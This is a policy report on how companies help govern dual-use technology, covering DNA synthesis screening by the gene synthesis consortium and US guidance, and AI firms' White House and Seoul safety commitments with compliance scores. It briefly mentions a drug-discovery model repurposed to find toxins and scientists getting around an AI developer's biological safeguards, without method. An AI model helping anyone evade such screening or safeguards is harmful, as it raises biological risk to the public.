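# AI and Biotechnology Companies in the Governance of Dual-Use Technology

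## Dual-use technology and the companies that build it

Dual-use technology can be used for both beneficial and harmful purposes. A technique for developing vaccines may also help someone make a weapon, and banning the technique would stop both. Private companies build most of the dual-use tools in biotechnology and artificial intelligence. Much security oversight therefore depends on what these companies agree to do: whom they serve, what they refuse, what they record and whom they tell.

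DNA synthesis is the standard example from biology. A customer sends a company a genetic sequence as a string of letters, and the company makes the molecule and ships it. (Laws and policies usually say "nucleic acid synthesis", which also covers RNA.) Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, call the technology "inherently dual use" because it supplies researchers who develop vaccines and treatments and could also supply someone who wants to build a dangerous pathogen. The chemistry is the same in both cases, but the sequence and the customer differ, so the industry has two kinds of check. In sequence screening, companies search the order for sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA or RNA that contribute to the danger of a pathogen or toxin. In customer screening, they check who is ordering and why.

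*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes a well-known case in which researchers used an AI model built to find medicines to search for toxic molecules instead. Within hours they had a list of tens of thousands of candidates, some already known and some new. Someone would still have to make the molecules, but if a model predicts toxicity well enough to help chemists avoid toxic molecules, they can use the same predictions to find them.

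### How much of it is in private hands

Frontier models, the general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time, come almost entirely from companies. The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey by the Stanford University institute HAI, lists 95 notable models for 2025. Companies made 87 of them, universities made one, and the rest came from collaborations and other bodies. OpenAI made 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. The research group Epoch AI selects the models by hand, so the list is not exhaustive, and "notable" is a broader category than "frontier". The figures still strongly suggest that industry dominates. Developers released 80 of the 95 models without their training code, which leaves outsiders little to inspect.

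The DNA market is harder to measure. A DNA provider is a company that sells synthetic DNA or RNA. *India's DNA synthesis landscape* (Namdeo and Ameneiros, 2026) puts the number of companies in the trade at over 700, but that includes resellers and distributors, so fewer companies actually make the molecules. Estimates of the market's value also differ widely. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) gives $5.95 billion for 2026, while *DNA Synthesis Market* (Roots Analysis) gives $1.46 billion, presumably because they define the market differently. By either estimate, the industry is small given how much of the responsibility for preventing biological attacks falls on it.

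The gene synthesis market was once very concentrated. When five companies founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC) in 2009 to run a common screening protocol, they estimated that together they held about 80 percent of the world's gene synthesis capacity, according to the IGSC's *World's Top Gene Synthesis Companies Establish Tough Biosecurity Screening Protocol*. That estimate covered only gene-length DNA and is far too old to describe the market in 2026. Zakaria and colleagues report that only 69 of the 700-odd known providers have screening that an outsider can identify from public information. Some of the others may screen without advertising it, and a handful of large providers could fill most orders, so the share of orders screened could be very different from the share of firms that screen. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that buyers in the United States account for 30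 to 40 percent of purchases worldwide, which gives American rules influence over foreign sellers too.

The price of gene synthesis has fallen from about $25 per base pair (one letter of the double-stranded sequence) in 1999 to under $0.15 now, according to the 2026 article *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life*. This helps research but makes security harder, because a manual review takes staff time whatever the order is worth. Van der Kley (2026) notes in *Voluntary Weapons Control* that some of the orders that most deserve a review bring in less than $100, and that price competition has squeezed the industry's margins for years.

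Market pressure does little to correct this. A company that neglects cybersecurity may well be robbed by criminals, but one that neglects biosecurity will probably suffer no direct harm, because the damage from a biological attack falls on the public and on governments (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, *Deterrence by Resilience*, 2026). Zakaria and colleagues add that a provider that skips screening can sell faster and more cheaply than one that screens properly, and may pick up the customers a careful rival would have questioned.

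### From a question to a molecule

Consider a harmless project, a new enzyme for use in medicine, and the companies it passes on its way from idea to test tube.

The scientist starts by asking a general-purpose model such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini to summarise the literature and help plan the work. OpenAI, Anthropic or Google runs the model on servers it controls, so the company can log the exchange, refuse to answer or close the account. These companies typically use classifiers, which are programs that block or flag requests and answers that look dangerous. How strict a company ought to be depends on uplift, which is how much more a person can do with the model than with other available resources, such as a search engine. Some developers have set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they say they will apply stronger safeguards. All of this assumes that the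 company hosts the model, because a developer cannot see how the scientist uses a model that is downloaded and run privately.

So far, the evidence for uplift is much stronger for computer-based tasks than for laboratory work. Chan and colleagues describe a randomised study of 153 people in which access to models from mid-2025 did not significantly improve novices' ability to complete laboratory tasks. They also describe a 2026 study, covering eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which novices with a model were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet. These results do not contradict each other, because the studies measured different things. The laboratory result may also be out of date, given how far models have advanced since mid-2025.

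The design comes from a biological design model, an AI model trained on biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other molecules. Google DeepMind hosts one version of AlphaFold 3, which predicts molecular structures, and the company EvolutionaryScale sells access to its protein model ESM3. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues set out several options for a company that hosts such a model. It can monitor the pattern of queries, demand further proof of identity, withhold an output, pass the case to a human reviewer or notify law enforcement. It can also restrict the model's riskiest functions to users whose identity, institution and purpose it has checked, an arrangement called trusted access. None of these measures works for a model that anyone can download. Control over this step is also not limited to a few companies. Chan and colleagues cite a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological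 tools across 76 countries.

At this point the scientist still has only text. To get a molecule, most laboratories order from a DNA provider, such as GenScript or Integrated DNA Technologies. The provider can screen the sequence and the customer, ask for evidence of a legitimate purpose, refuse the order and keep a record of it. Mehta and Hopkins regard synthesis as the key chokepoint, because every design must go through it to become physical genetic material, regardless of which AI model, if any, produced it.

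A benchtop synthesizer lets a laboratory make DNA itself instead of ordering it. Guidance from the US health department, HHS (2023), described such equipment as increasingly common. Its manufacturer can vet buyers before a sale and build sequence screening into the device. Without built-in checks, the manufacturer cannot refuse anything after the sale.

Finally, someone has to do the laboratory work. If the scientist hires a contract research organisation, or a "cloud lab" that runs experiments from instructions sent over the internet, that company can ask what the work is for and decline it, and it has a record of the instructions. A team with its own laboratory deals only with its ordinary suppliers at this stage, so its employer may be the only one in a position to object.

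No company in this sequence sees the whole project. The AI developer knows what the scientist asked and the DNA provider knows what they ordered, but neither knows both. A request that looks odd to one of them might look alarming to someone who had both pieces of information.

### What the law covers

Binding law covers only parts of this chain. The Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty that bans the development and stockpiling of biological weapons, places its obligations on states, so it binds a private company only through the laws its own government has enacted. Van der Kley observes that the treaty has traditionally focused on weapons from state-run facilities, whereas most capacity in virology and synthetic biology is now in companies and universities. *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, also from 2026, finds no binding global standard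 requiring every provider to screen sequences and customers in the same way.

In the United States, the main scheme backed by statute is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession, use and transfer of listed biological agents and toxins. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no single overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity carries enforceable penalties beyond those in this program. Anyone who holds a listed agent must have security and safety plans, which the government reviews and certifies. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues find almost no other federal regulation or oversight of agents that are not on the list. A list works for known dangers but is poorly suited to new designs, which AI models are increasingly good at producing.

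Much of the remaining federal control depends on conditions attached to funding. A White House policy of July 2026 restricts dangerous gain-of-function research, which is roughly work that makes a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The Congressional Research Service notes that the policy does not restrict purely computational research unless an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern, is involved. The policy of November 2026 requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop equipment only from certified suppliers. These conditions apply widely, since federal funds support about three quarters of American life sciences research by one estimate that Mehta and Hopkins cite, but they do not apply to a company spending its own money. Export controls cover some powerful synthesizers that cross the border, but not most benchtop models on the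 market or sales within the country.

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that would make screening compulsory for every business that makes or sells synthetic nucleic acids in the EU. Mehta and Hopkins expect it to be adopted in 2027.

Congress has enacted no general safety requirements for AI models. A California law of September 2025 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. New York enacted a similar law in December 2025. The EU's AI Act requires adversarial testing, risk evaluation and incident reporting for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". These laws identify the developers and models they cover largely by computing power, spending or revenue, which are poor proxies for biological danger. A specialised biological design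 model can be smaller and cheaper than frontier models and so escape the strictest duties. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues want Congress to close this gap with rules based on a model's biological capabilities.

### How companies take part

Companies set some of the rules where the law does not, and they also influence how much the law covers. They write standards such as the IGSC protocol. There is now also an international standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, though no country has to adopt it. Companies let governments test their models. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US standards agency NIST, assesses advanced models for national security risks, but only if the developer agrees. Companies also publish threat reports on the misuse they detect. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic described scientists who had got around its biological safeguards.

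Gene synthesis companies also share information, though less than they could. Van der Kley notes that the IGSC tracks orders for known pathogens across providers, and argues for extending this to all gene orders and having governments run it. Companies have a reason not to share their customer lists, which are commercially sensitive, and governments hold data about people that providers cannot check. The proposal seems right, at least for customer screening, because a sales department is badly placed to investigate its own clients.

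Companies also advise legislators, as Anthropic did in June 2026 when it proposed duties for frontier developers, including accountability to a government agency. They lobby against rules they dislike, too. Sherwood-Randall and colleagues report that Meta and OpenAI publicly opposed a stricter California AI safety bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, while Google, Microsoft and Anthropic sought substantial changes to it. OpenAI later urged the federal government to override state AI laws.

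DNA companies have mostly taken the opposite position. Several have asked for mandatory screening, most recently in a 2026 open letter to Congress that AI companies joined. Mehta and Hopkins find it relatively rare for an industry to ask for requirements like this, but a firm that already pays for screening gains when its rivals have to pay too. Mehta and Hopkins also warn that the resulting rules could be ones that only large incumbents can comfortably afford. This is a reason to read the details of what companies ask for, but not to think they are wrong about screening.

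Most of this activity rests on voluntary commitments, which are public promises that the law does not require companies to make. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks for frontier AI in 2025, and describes most risk management as still voluntary. Such promises vary widely in value. Four questions help distinguish them, and apply equally to each case that follows, from the IGSC's protocol of 2009 to the federal policy of November 2026.

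1. **What did the companies promise?** A promise to refuse any order that fails a stated check is one that an outsider could catch a company breaking. A promise to take biosecurity seriously is not.
2. **Who checks?** It may be the company itself, an auditor it hires, a government agency or nobody. An agency that needs the developer's consent to run a test is a weaker check than one that can insist.
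3. **Who pays?** Where the careful company bears the whole cost, its competitors have a standing reason to be less careful. Governments can shift some of the cost through tax credits or a preference in public contracts, both of which Sherwood-Randall and colleagues recommend.
4. **What follows a breach?** For a voluntary commitment the answer may be some bad press. Even legal penalties differ widely in weight. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, but the law applies only to firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so a single fine comes to less than 0.2 percent of a year's takings. The proposed EU Biotech Act would allow penalties of up to 5 percent of global revenue.

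## The gene synthesis consortium: companies screening their own orders

The gene synthesis industry began screening its orders before any government asked it to. Much of the original worry dates from 2002, when three scientists at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They worked from the published sequence and bought the pieces from commercial suppliers. Virologists already knew how to produce the virus from a DNA copy of its genome, as Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026) point out in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. The Stony Brook team was the first to do it without a sample of the virus. One of the three, Eckard Wimmer, told the *New York Times* that they meant the work as a warning.

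### How the companies came to write rules

Blue Heron Biotech, founded in 1999, was one of the first companies to check orders for dangerous sequences. After the anthrax letters of 2001, it agreed to try Blackwatch, a program from the Seattle firm Craic Computing that compared each order with the genomes of select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law controls most tightly. Blue Heron could run the comparison without sending a customer's confidential design to an outside database. A person had to follow up any match, and companies largely improvised how to do this. Staff at Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) complained that there was no standard way to screen customers and that, apart from export controls, no regulation covered how to verify them.

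Two events then made the companies nervous. In December 2004 Congress made it a crime to synthesise the smallpox virus without authorisation, with a minimum sentence of 25 years. The law defined the virus so broadly that it arguably included the virus used in the vaccine, and DNA companies feared that filling an ordinary order could make them accomplices to a felony. In June 2006 a reporter for the *Guardian* invented a company and had a fragment of smallpox DNA delivered to a house in London. The fragment contained only 78 of the genome's about 185,000 letters, so it threatened the industry's reputation more than anyone's health.

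That summer Blue Heron, IDT and five other firms formed a consortium to harmonise their security practices and to lobby for sensible regulation before anything bad happened. They worked out with the FBI how a company should report a suspicious order. But the consortium relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

A group of German firms drafted a code of conduct under which human experts would examine worrying matches. Expert review was expensive, and in July 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a fully automatic check against a fixed list of sequences. This was cheaper and faster but would have caught less. *Nature* called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the proposal was weaker than what many firms already did, and its backers withdrew it by September. This was a good result for self-regulation, though the cost of expert review has remained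 a problem for the industry.

GeneArt and DNA2.0 then joined Blue Heron, IDT and GenScript in founding the IGSC, which they announced on 19 November 2009. Its Harmonized Screening Protocol resembled the German code and kept the human reviewer. The members promised to screen every sequence and every customer, keep records, refuse and report problem orders, and comply with regulations. According to Mehta and Hopkins, one purpose was to stop a buyer from going from company to company until one agreed to sell without screening.

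### The guidance of 2010 and 2023

In December 2006, a federal advisory board had recommended that the US government mandate common screening standards and tie research funding to the use of compliant suppliers. An interagency group preferred voluntary guidelines, which would be easier to update and would not need a regulator. The US health department, HHS, published a draft eight days after the IGSC's launch and the final version in October 2010. HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers of Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA* stated that following it was voluntary, but reminded companies of their existing duties under other laws.

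HHS asked providers to verify each customer's identity, look for warning signs and compare the order with a public database. If the closest match belonged to a regulated pathogen or toxin, the provider was to ask how the customer planned to use the order, and to contact the FBI if the answers did not resolve the concern. Gerhard explains in *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing* that HHS had providers consider only the best match, whereas the IGSC had a person review the whole list of similar sequences. Some people in the industry considered the federal guidance a lower standard than the one they already followed.

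HHS revised the guidance in October 2023. The White House had begun a review in 2018, which lapsed until HHS restarted it in 2020. The main changes, as ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening* and Epstein and colleagues describe them, were these (ASPR is the HHS office responsible for the guidance):

| | 2010 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Material | Double-stranded DNA | DNA and RNA, single- or double-stranded |
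| Sequences to flag | Those unique to regulated agents | Any that contribute to disease or toxicity, as soon as this is practical |
| Shortest stretch to detect | 200 letters | 50 letters |
| Who should act | DNA providers | Also resellers, research institutions, users and makers of benchtop synthesizers |
| Records | 8 years | At least 3 years, and 8 if possible |
| Legal force | Voluntary | Voluntary |

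The wider definition of a sequence of concern is the hardest change to carry out. In 2010, commenters asked HHS for a database of dangerous sequences, but HHS declined because nobody could yet define them objectively. A National Academies study that year found it impossible to predict from a sequence alone whether an organism would cause disease. In 2023, HHS conceded that a full database might still not exist and encouraged industry groups to keep working on one. Companies that follow the new guidance therefore have to decide for themselves which unregulated sequences are dangerous, and they may disagree.

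### An order under the current protocol

The IGSC has revised its protocol three times, most recently in September 2024, when it published version 3.0 to match the new federal guidance more closely. A university laboratory that works on vaccines might order a gene that partly resembles one from a regulated pathogen.

The provider first collects the customer's name, institution, address, phone number and email, and checks the name against national databases. A large provider has to automate this because it receives so many orders.

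The provider then compares the whole sequence with the IGSC's Regulated Pathogen Database and with at least one public databank, such as GenBank, which the US National Institutes of Health runs. It also translates the DNA into the protein it encodes and compares that too. The IGSC compiles its database from the US select agent list, the list of the Australia Group (governments that coordinate their export controls) and other national lists, and has committed to updating it every year. In this case the software finds the resemblance and flags the order.

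An expert then reviews the match and accepts the order, accepts it subject to a further check of the customer, or rejects it. This review is needed because a match is weak evidence of danger. *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025), the Engineering Biology Research Consortium's report on workshops with DNA providers and others, notes that many sequences unique to regulated agents are benign and that some hazardous sequences come from unregulated organisms.

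An expert who wants to know more about the laboratory checks whether it is a legitimate customer with a legitimate use. IGSC members have promised to supply genes from regulated pathogens only to "bona fide" laboratories in government, universities, non-profit institutes or industry. Diggans and Leproust (2019), of the DNA provider Twist Bioscience, quote the rule in *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis*. Version 3.0 advises the provider to consider whether the customer seems knowledgeable and consistent, and to have enough expertise to follow the research. It also bars members from selling DNA from regulated pathogens to a reseller unless the reseller identifies the end users and demonstrates that they comply.

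The customer check is the least settled part of the process. Sarah Carter, a policy consultant whom Gerhard interviewed, said that flagged orders almost always turn out to have a legitimate purpose, but that there is no solid consensus on what counts as legitimate. Two careful reviewers could disagree about the same laboratory's answers. EBRC advises providers to decline any order for a sequence of concern when they cannot verify that the customer is legitimate.

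A provider that refuses an order may also have to report it. In the United States, HHS directs companies to contact the weapons of mass destruction coordinator at the nearest FBI field office. Epstein and colleagues observe that reporting is difficult for a business, because customers expect it to protect their intellectual property and may not welcome a supplier that talks to law enforcement. IGSC members also keep the screening record of every gene order for at least eight years.

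Members describe their own procedures in much less detail. Elegen's *Biosecurity Screening*, a customer support page, says that the company sorts every sequence into IGSC risk levels by automated analysis and manual review, verifies that every customer is a legitimate researcher, and may ask for more information. The page does not show how well this screening works.

### Who checks the members

To join the IGSC, a company must show that it can screen orders. After that, no one tests it again, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). The entrance test is not very demanding either. The workshop report *Testing Sequence Screening* describes two sets of sequences that the IGSC uses to test new members, a small set of controlled sequences and a set of 1,000 mostly uncontrolled ones. Neither set is meant to be comprehensive, and both are significantly out of date.

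According to EBRC's 2025 report, the companies also had no means of measuring how well their own screening performed. *Progress And Prospects For a Nucleic Acid Screening Test Set* (2024) describes an IGSC working group's attempt to build a shared test. The group found it hard to write an answer key because governments had not made clear which sequences a provider should flag. It became a separate body, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, later in 2024. Epstein and colleagues report that, as of June 2026, the consortium had published a roadmap but no test sets or standards.

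Kane and Parker (2024) interviewed 18 companies for *Screening State of Play*. The companies shared the attitude that every order was potentially dangerous until checks showed otherwise, but they differed widely in how sensitive their screening was and how they monitored it. Kane and Parker blamed these differences on the lack of standardised oversight. Beal and Alexanian (2025), in *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers*, write that there is still no agreed way to verify whether a provider screens effectively. They want industry to write the standards with regulators taking part, so that governments have something definite to enforce.

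In 2024 outside researchers reported that they had placed test orders with DNA providers and that many, including IGSC members, had filled orders they should have questioned. The IGSC called the study misleading. It said its members had correctly screened both the sequences and the customer, and knew that the orders were connected with prominent laboratories at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

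The reply has some merit. The protocol allows members to supply established laboratories at well-known universities, so a test that uses one cannot show how the same companies would treat a stranger. But nobody outside the companies could inspect the work that the IGSC was defending, so an outsider could not tell whether a provider had reviewed an order carefully or not at all before shipping it. Independent auditors could check this regularly, using records that members already keep.

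### How much of the market they cover

The IGSC grew from five members in 2009 to 23 in 2022, by EBRC's count. It has been a non-profit corporation since 2015. IGSC's *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Adds New Global Members To Advance Biosecurity Objectives* (2017) announced new members in South Korea, China and the United Kingdom.

The usual estimate of the consortium's market share is still 80 percent, the figure its founders gave in 2009 for its share of gene synthesis capacity. The trade magazine GEN reported at the time that the world had 40 to 50 gene synthesis companies. The IGSC repeated the 80 percent figure in January 2018, in *International Gene Synthesis Consortium Updates Screening Protocols for Synthetic DNA Products*. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit security organisation, also uses it on an undated project page, but for the members' share of the whole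 DNA synthesis market. NTI concludes that about one order in five probably goes unscreened. Hovde, Weathers and Franz still gave 20 percent as the experts' estimate in *Competitive Compliance* (January 2026).

The figure for the consortium's market share may be roughly right, but it would be surprising if the share had stayed the same while the industry changed so much. More likely, people have repeated the figure without measuring it again. Estimating unscreened orders from market share is also unreliable, because it assumes that every member screens every order, that no other company screens at all, and that orders are spread across companies in the same way as sales.

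The consortium's share is much smaller when measured by number of companies. Its 23 members in 2022 would be about 3 percent of the roughly 700 known suppliers, which IBBIS, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, has traced to 81 countries. Both measures could be accurate, since Hovde and colleagues attribute a significant portion of the bulk market to about four companies, including the IGSC founders IDT and GenScript. But small companies matter more for security than their sales suggest, because a customer refused by the large companies needs only one other supplier. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) of Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds biosecurity work, accordingly base their target on the number of companies rather than market share. They want more than 80 percent of companies to screen both orders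 and customers by 2030.

### What screening costs, and who saves by skipping it

The companies pay for all this themselves. An illustrative example, with invented figures, shows why that is a problem.

A provider sells a piece of DNA for $100. Its costs before screening are $90, which leaves a margin of $10. Routine screening costs $3 per order, and one order in a hundred also needs $100 worth of an expert's time, which adds an average of $1 per order. Screening therefore costs $4 per order, or 40 percent of the margin, and leaves the provider with $6. A rival that skips screening keeps the full $10. It could also cut its price to $96, earn the same $6 as the provider that screens, and take its customers. The rival is a free rider because it benefits from the industry's good reputation without contributing to the industry's security.

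A flagged order is worse for the company than the average order. The provider pays $3 for routine screening and $100 for expert review on an order with a $10 margin, so it loses $93 even if the order proves legitimate and ships. It needs the profit from 14 unflagged orders, at $7 each, to make up the loss. Conscientious staff will do the review anyway, but the company has a financial reason to keep it short.

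Screening takes a larger share of the margin on cheaper orders. If competition halves the price to $50 and the margin to $5, the same $4 screening cost takes 80 percent of the margin. On a specialised $1,000 order with a $100 margin, it takes 4 percent. NTI describes screening as a growing burden on companies, and respondents to HHS's 2020 request for comments reported that it had risen markedly as a share of the cost of making short pieces of DNA.

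Hovde and colleagues are less worried about the cost. They argue for mandatory screening, and two of them are from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, so they have some reason to present it as affordable. They describe screening tools as fairly cheap and human review as more expensive, and they consider screening a relatively small share of operating costs for companies that make long or difficult sequences. This is compatible with the example, where $4 is only 4 percent of the price. The $4 still matters because the margin is thin, and a company looks at its margin to decide whether it can match a rival's price.

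A British cost-benefit analysis estimated that mandatory screening would return about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent. Any such ratio depends heavily on guesses about how likely an attack is and how much screening would reduce that likelihood. Even if the estimate is accurate, the provider pays for screening while the public gets most of the benefit.

Some burdens of screening are harder to put into the example. A review delays the order, and a careful provider can lose customers as a result, as Beal and Alexanian warn. Nearly all the providers and scientists whom Hovde and colleagues interviewed said the biggest burden was uncertainty about what counts as "good enough" screening. Companies do not know whether they are spending too much compared with their competitors, and customers do not know which orders a company will flag or what documents it will ask for.

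Free software means that a small company no longer has to develop its own screening tools, a cost that *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) lists among the obstacles to wider adoption. IBBIS, launched in 2024, offers the Common Mechanism, an open-source program that any provider can run. SecureDNA, which began at the MIT Media Lab in 2019, offers a free system that aims to fully automate sequence screening and minimize false alarms. It encrypts both the customer's order and the database of dangerous sequences and compares them in encrypted form, so the customer's design stays confidential and nobody can use the database to find dangerous sequences to order. Commercial firms also sell packages that handle both the sequence and the customer checks.

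These tools make it harder for a company to claim that it cannot afford to screen, but they do not remove the free-rider problem. If free software eliminated the routine $3 cost in the example, the expert's time would still cost an average of $1 per order, or 10 percent of the margin. The company would also still have to question customers and sometimes turn down sales. A tool with fewer false alarms would help more than a free one, because fewer orders would reach the expert.

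### What the industry could not compel

Self-regulation achieved a good deal. Competing companies agreed on a common procedure, built a shared database and kept human review even though a cheaper standard was available. HHS wrote its 2010 guidance with the industry's existing protocols in mind, and in 2015 the J. Craig Venter Institute, a genomics research organisation, found that voluntary compliance with it was widespread. In 2022 California passed a law directing its public universities to consider the IGSC's criteria when choosing DNA suppliers. A government starting from nothing in 2009 would probably not have got a workable system running faster.

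But the IGSC has no authority over companies that don't join, and limited means of checking whether its members keep their commitments. Jason Gammack, chief executive of the DNA provider Ansa Biotechnologies, calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". He argues in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that if companies must choose between guaranteed revenue and voluntary guidance, one will eventually choose the revenue. The incentive he describes is real, although he has a commercial interest in a law that binds his competitors.

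The law punishes companies for some unauthorised sales but not for failing to screen orders. *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024), a paper by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, found that no US law required a provider to act on a concerning order. Version 3.0 of the IGSC protocol warns members that they are nonetheless liable if they supply a controlled sequence to someone who is not authorised to have it. This liability gives companies a good reason to screen for listed pathogens, but much less reason to look for dangerous sequences outside the lists or new ones that AI models design.

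The other penalty is bad publicity. Industry representatives have said that even a near miss could devastate the whole sector if the public blamed synthetic DNA for it. Careful firms would suffer along with the careless one, which is one reason they want rules that apply to every company.

A 2021 Maryland bill would have required gene synthesis providers to obtain certification and fined those operating without it up to $1,000 a day. The Maryland Tech Council, a trade association, argued for federal regulation instead of a patchwork of state laws, and the bill's sponsors withdrew it before a vote. The Venter Institute had pointed out in 2015 that requiring federally funded researchers to buy from companies that screen orders would give providers a strong incentive to comply. The White House first adopted such a condition in 2024, withdrew it before it had fully taken effect, and issued a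 replacement in November 2026.

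## The White House and Seoul commitments: what AI companies promised and did

The gene synthesis companies wrote their own rules before federal guidance followed, but with AI the White House acted first. In July 2023 it secured eight voluntary commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

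### The eight White House commitments

In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), the version for the September group, the companies promised to:

1. test new models for dangerous abilities, using both their own staff and outsiders
2. share information about risks with each other and with governments
3. protect unreleased model weights
4. reward outsiders who find and report weaknesses
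5. help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
6. publish reports on what their models can do, where they fail and how people should use them
7. research societal risks such as bias and loss of privacy
8. build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

Of the commitments, the one on testing deals most directly with weapons. The companies agreed to red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model behave harmfully. They promised to pay significant attention to whether a model makes it easier to develop, acquire or use biological, chemical or radiological weapons, and whether it helps people find and exploit software flaws. According to the text, the same cyber abilities can also be useful for defence. The companies also promised to draw on independent experts, but each could choose its own, and none had to hold back a model because of its test results.

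The companies promised to set up or join a forum for sharing standards, news of dangerous capabilities and reports of attempts to get around safeguards. They also promised to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns during training, from theft. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, account checks or logs. The companies agreed to give access only to staff who need it, to store the weights securely and to run a programme for detecting insider threats.

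The commitments covered less than the list suggests. The July version, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), applied only to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and every other model then released. The September version applied only to models more powerful than the signatory's own best model. Read literally, neither version covered models already on sale. Both would also exclude a biological design model, however dangerous its specialised abilities, unless it were the most powerful model overall.

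Nobody was responsible for checking whether the companies complied, and the commitments included no penalties. The companies said they intended the commitments to last until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force. The text does not specify whether a state or foreign law would count.

### What Seoul added

In May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced a second set of promises at the AI summit in Seoul. Nine of the 16 companies that agreed to them had already signed the White House commitments. The other seven were xAI and companies from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates.

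The main addition in the Seoul commitments was a rule for when to stop developing or deploying a model. According to AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework would set thresholds at which severe risks would become intolerable without further safeguards, and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

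For example, a company might decide that it would be intolerable for a model to help a novice make a biological weapon. If tests suggested that a new model could do this, the company would have to add safeguards, such as stricter classifiers, and withhold the model if it judged them inadequate. The White House commitments required the company to run the tests and publish a report, but not to act on the results.

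The weakness is that the company makes every judgement in this example. It sets the threshold, with input from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether the model has crossed it. It can change its approach if it explains the change publicly. It can also withhold details that are dangerous or commercially sensitive, though it promised to share more with trusted bodies such as its home government.

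The frameworks at least gave outsiders something to assess, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded those of twelve developers against 65 criteria. Four major developers had also agreed at the Bletchley summit in November 2023 to open their systems to outside testing before release. But by late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

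### How the companies scored

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) is the most detailed test of whether companies kept those commitments. Wang, Huang and colleagues split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, taken from their wording, and scored all 16 companies on each. A company received one point for each indicator that its public documents showed it had met. Two researchers scored every case separately and agreed on 75.6 percent of them, and the whole team discussed the rest.

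Wang and colleagues used only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, excluding press reports and leaks. They also did not accept a company's claim of compliance as proof. Meta, for instance, said it had fulfilled the promise on information sharing by publishing material about its models. They credited Meta for public reporting instead, because they wanted evidence that it had shared information beyond what was already public.

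The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple, which had signed only months before the cut-off, came last with 13 percent. The average varied greatly between commitments:

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recognisable AI content | 92% |
| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
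| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for reporting weaknesses | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 17% or 23% |

The top score is inflated because half the companies made no audio or image models and received points for a promise that did not apply to them. The eight that did make such models averaged 84 percent, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

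The study gives two figures for weight security because it lists Palantir's score as 0 percent in one place and 100 percent in another. By either figure, at least ten of the 16 companies scored zero.

The results on biological and cyber risks were also poor. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that their red-teaming had covered every risk area in the commitment. They were also the only two to get the point for sharing information with the government, because they had agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. All 16 companies got the point for joining a forum because they had joined the institute's consortium, but only seven showed that they belonged to a forum that shared information about risks.

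The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, against 44.6 percent for the eight that signed in September. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for everyone else. The two comparisons largely overlap, because the July group consisted of the six Forum members plus Inflection. Inflection scored only 37 percent, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself. The six Forum members also had the most reason to document work on frontier models, because they were building them.

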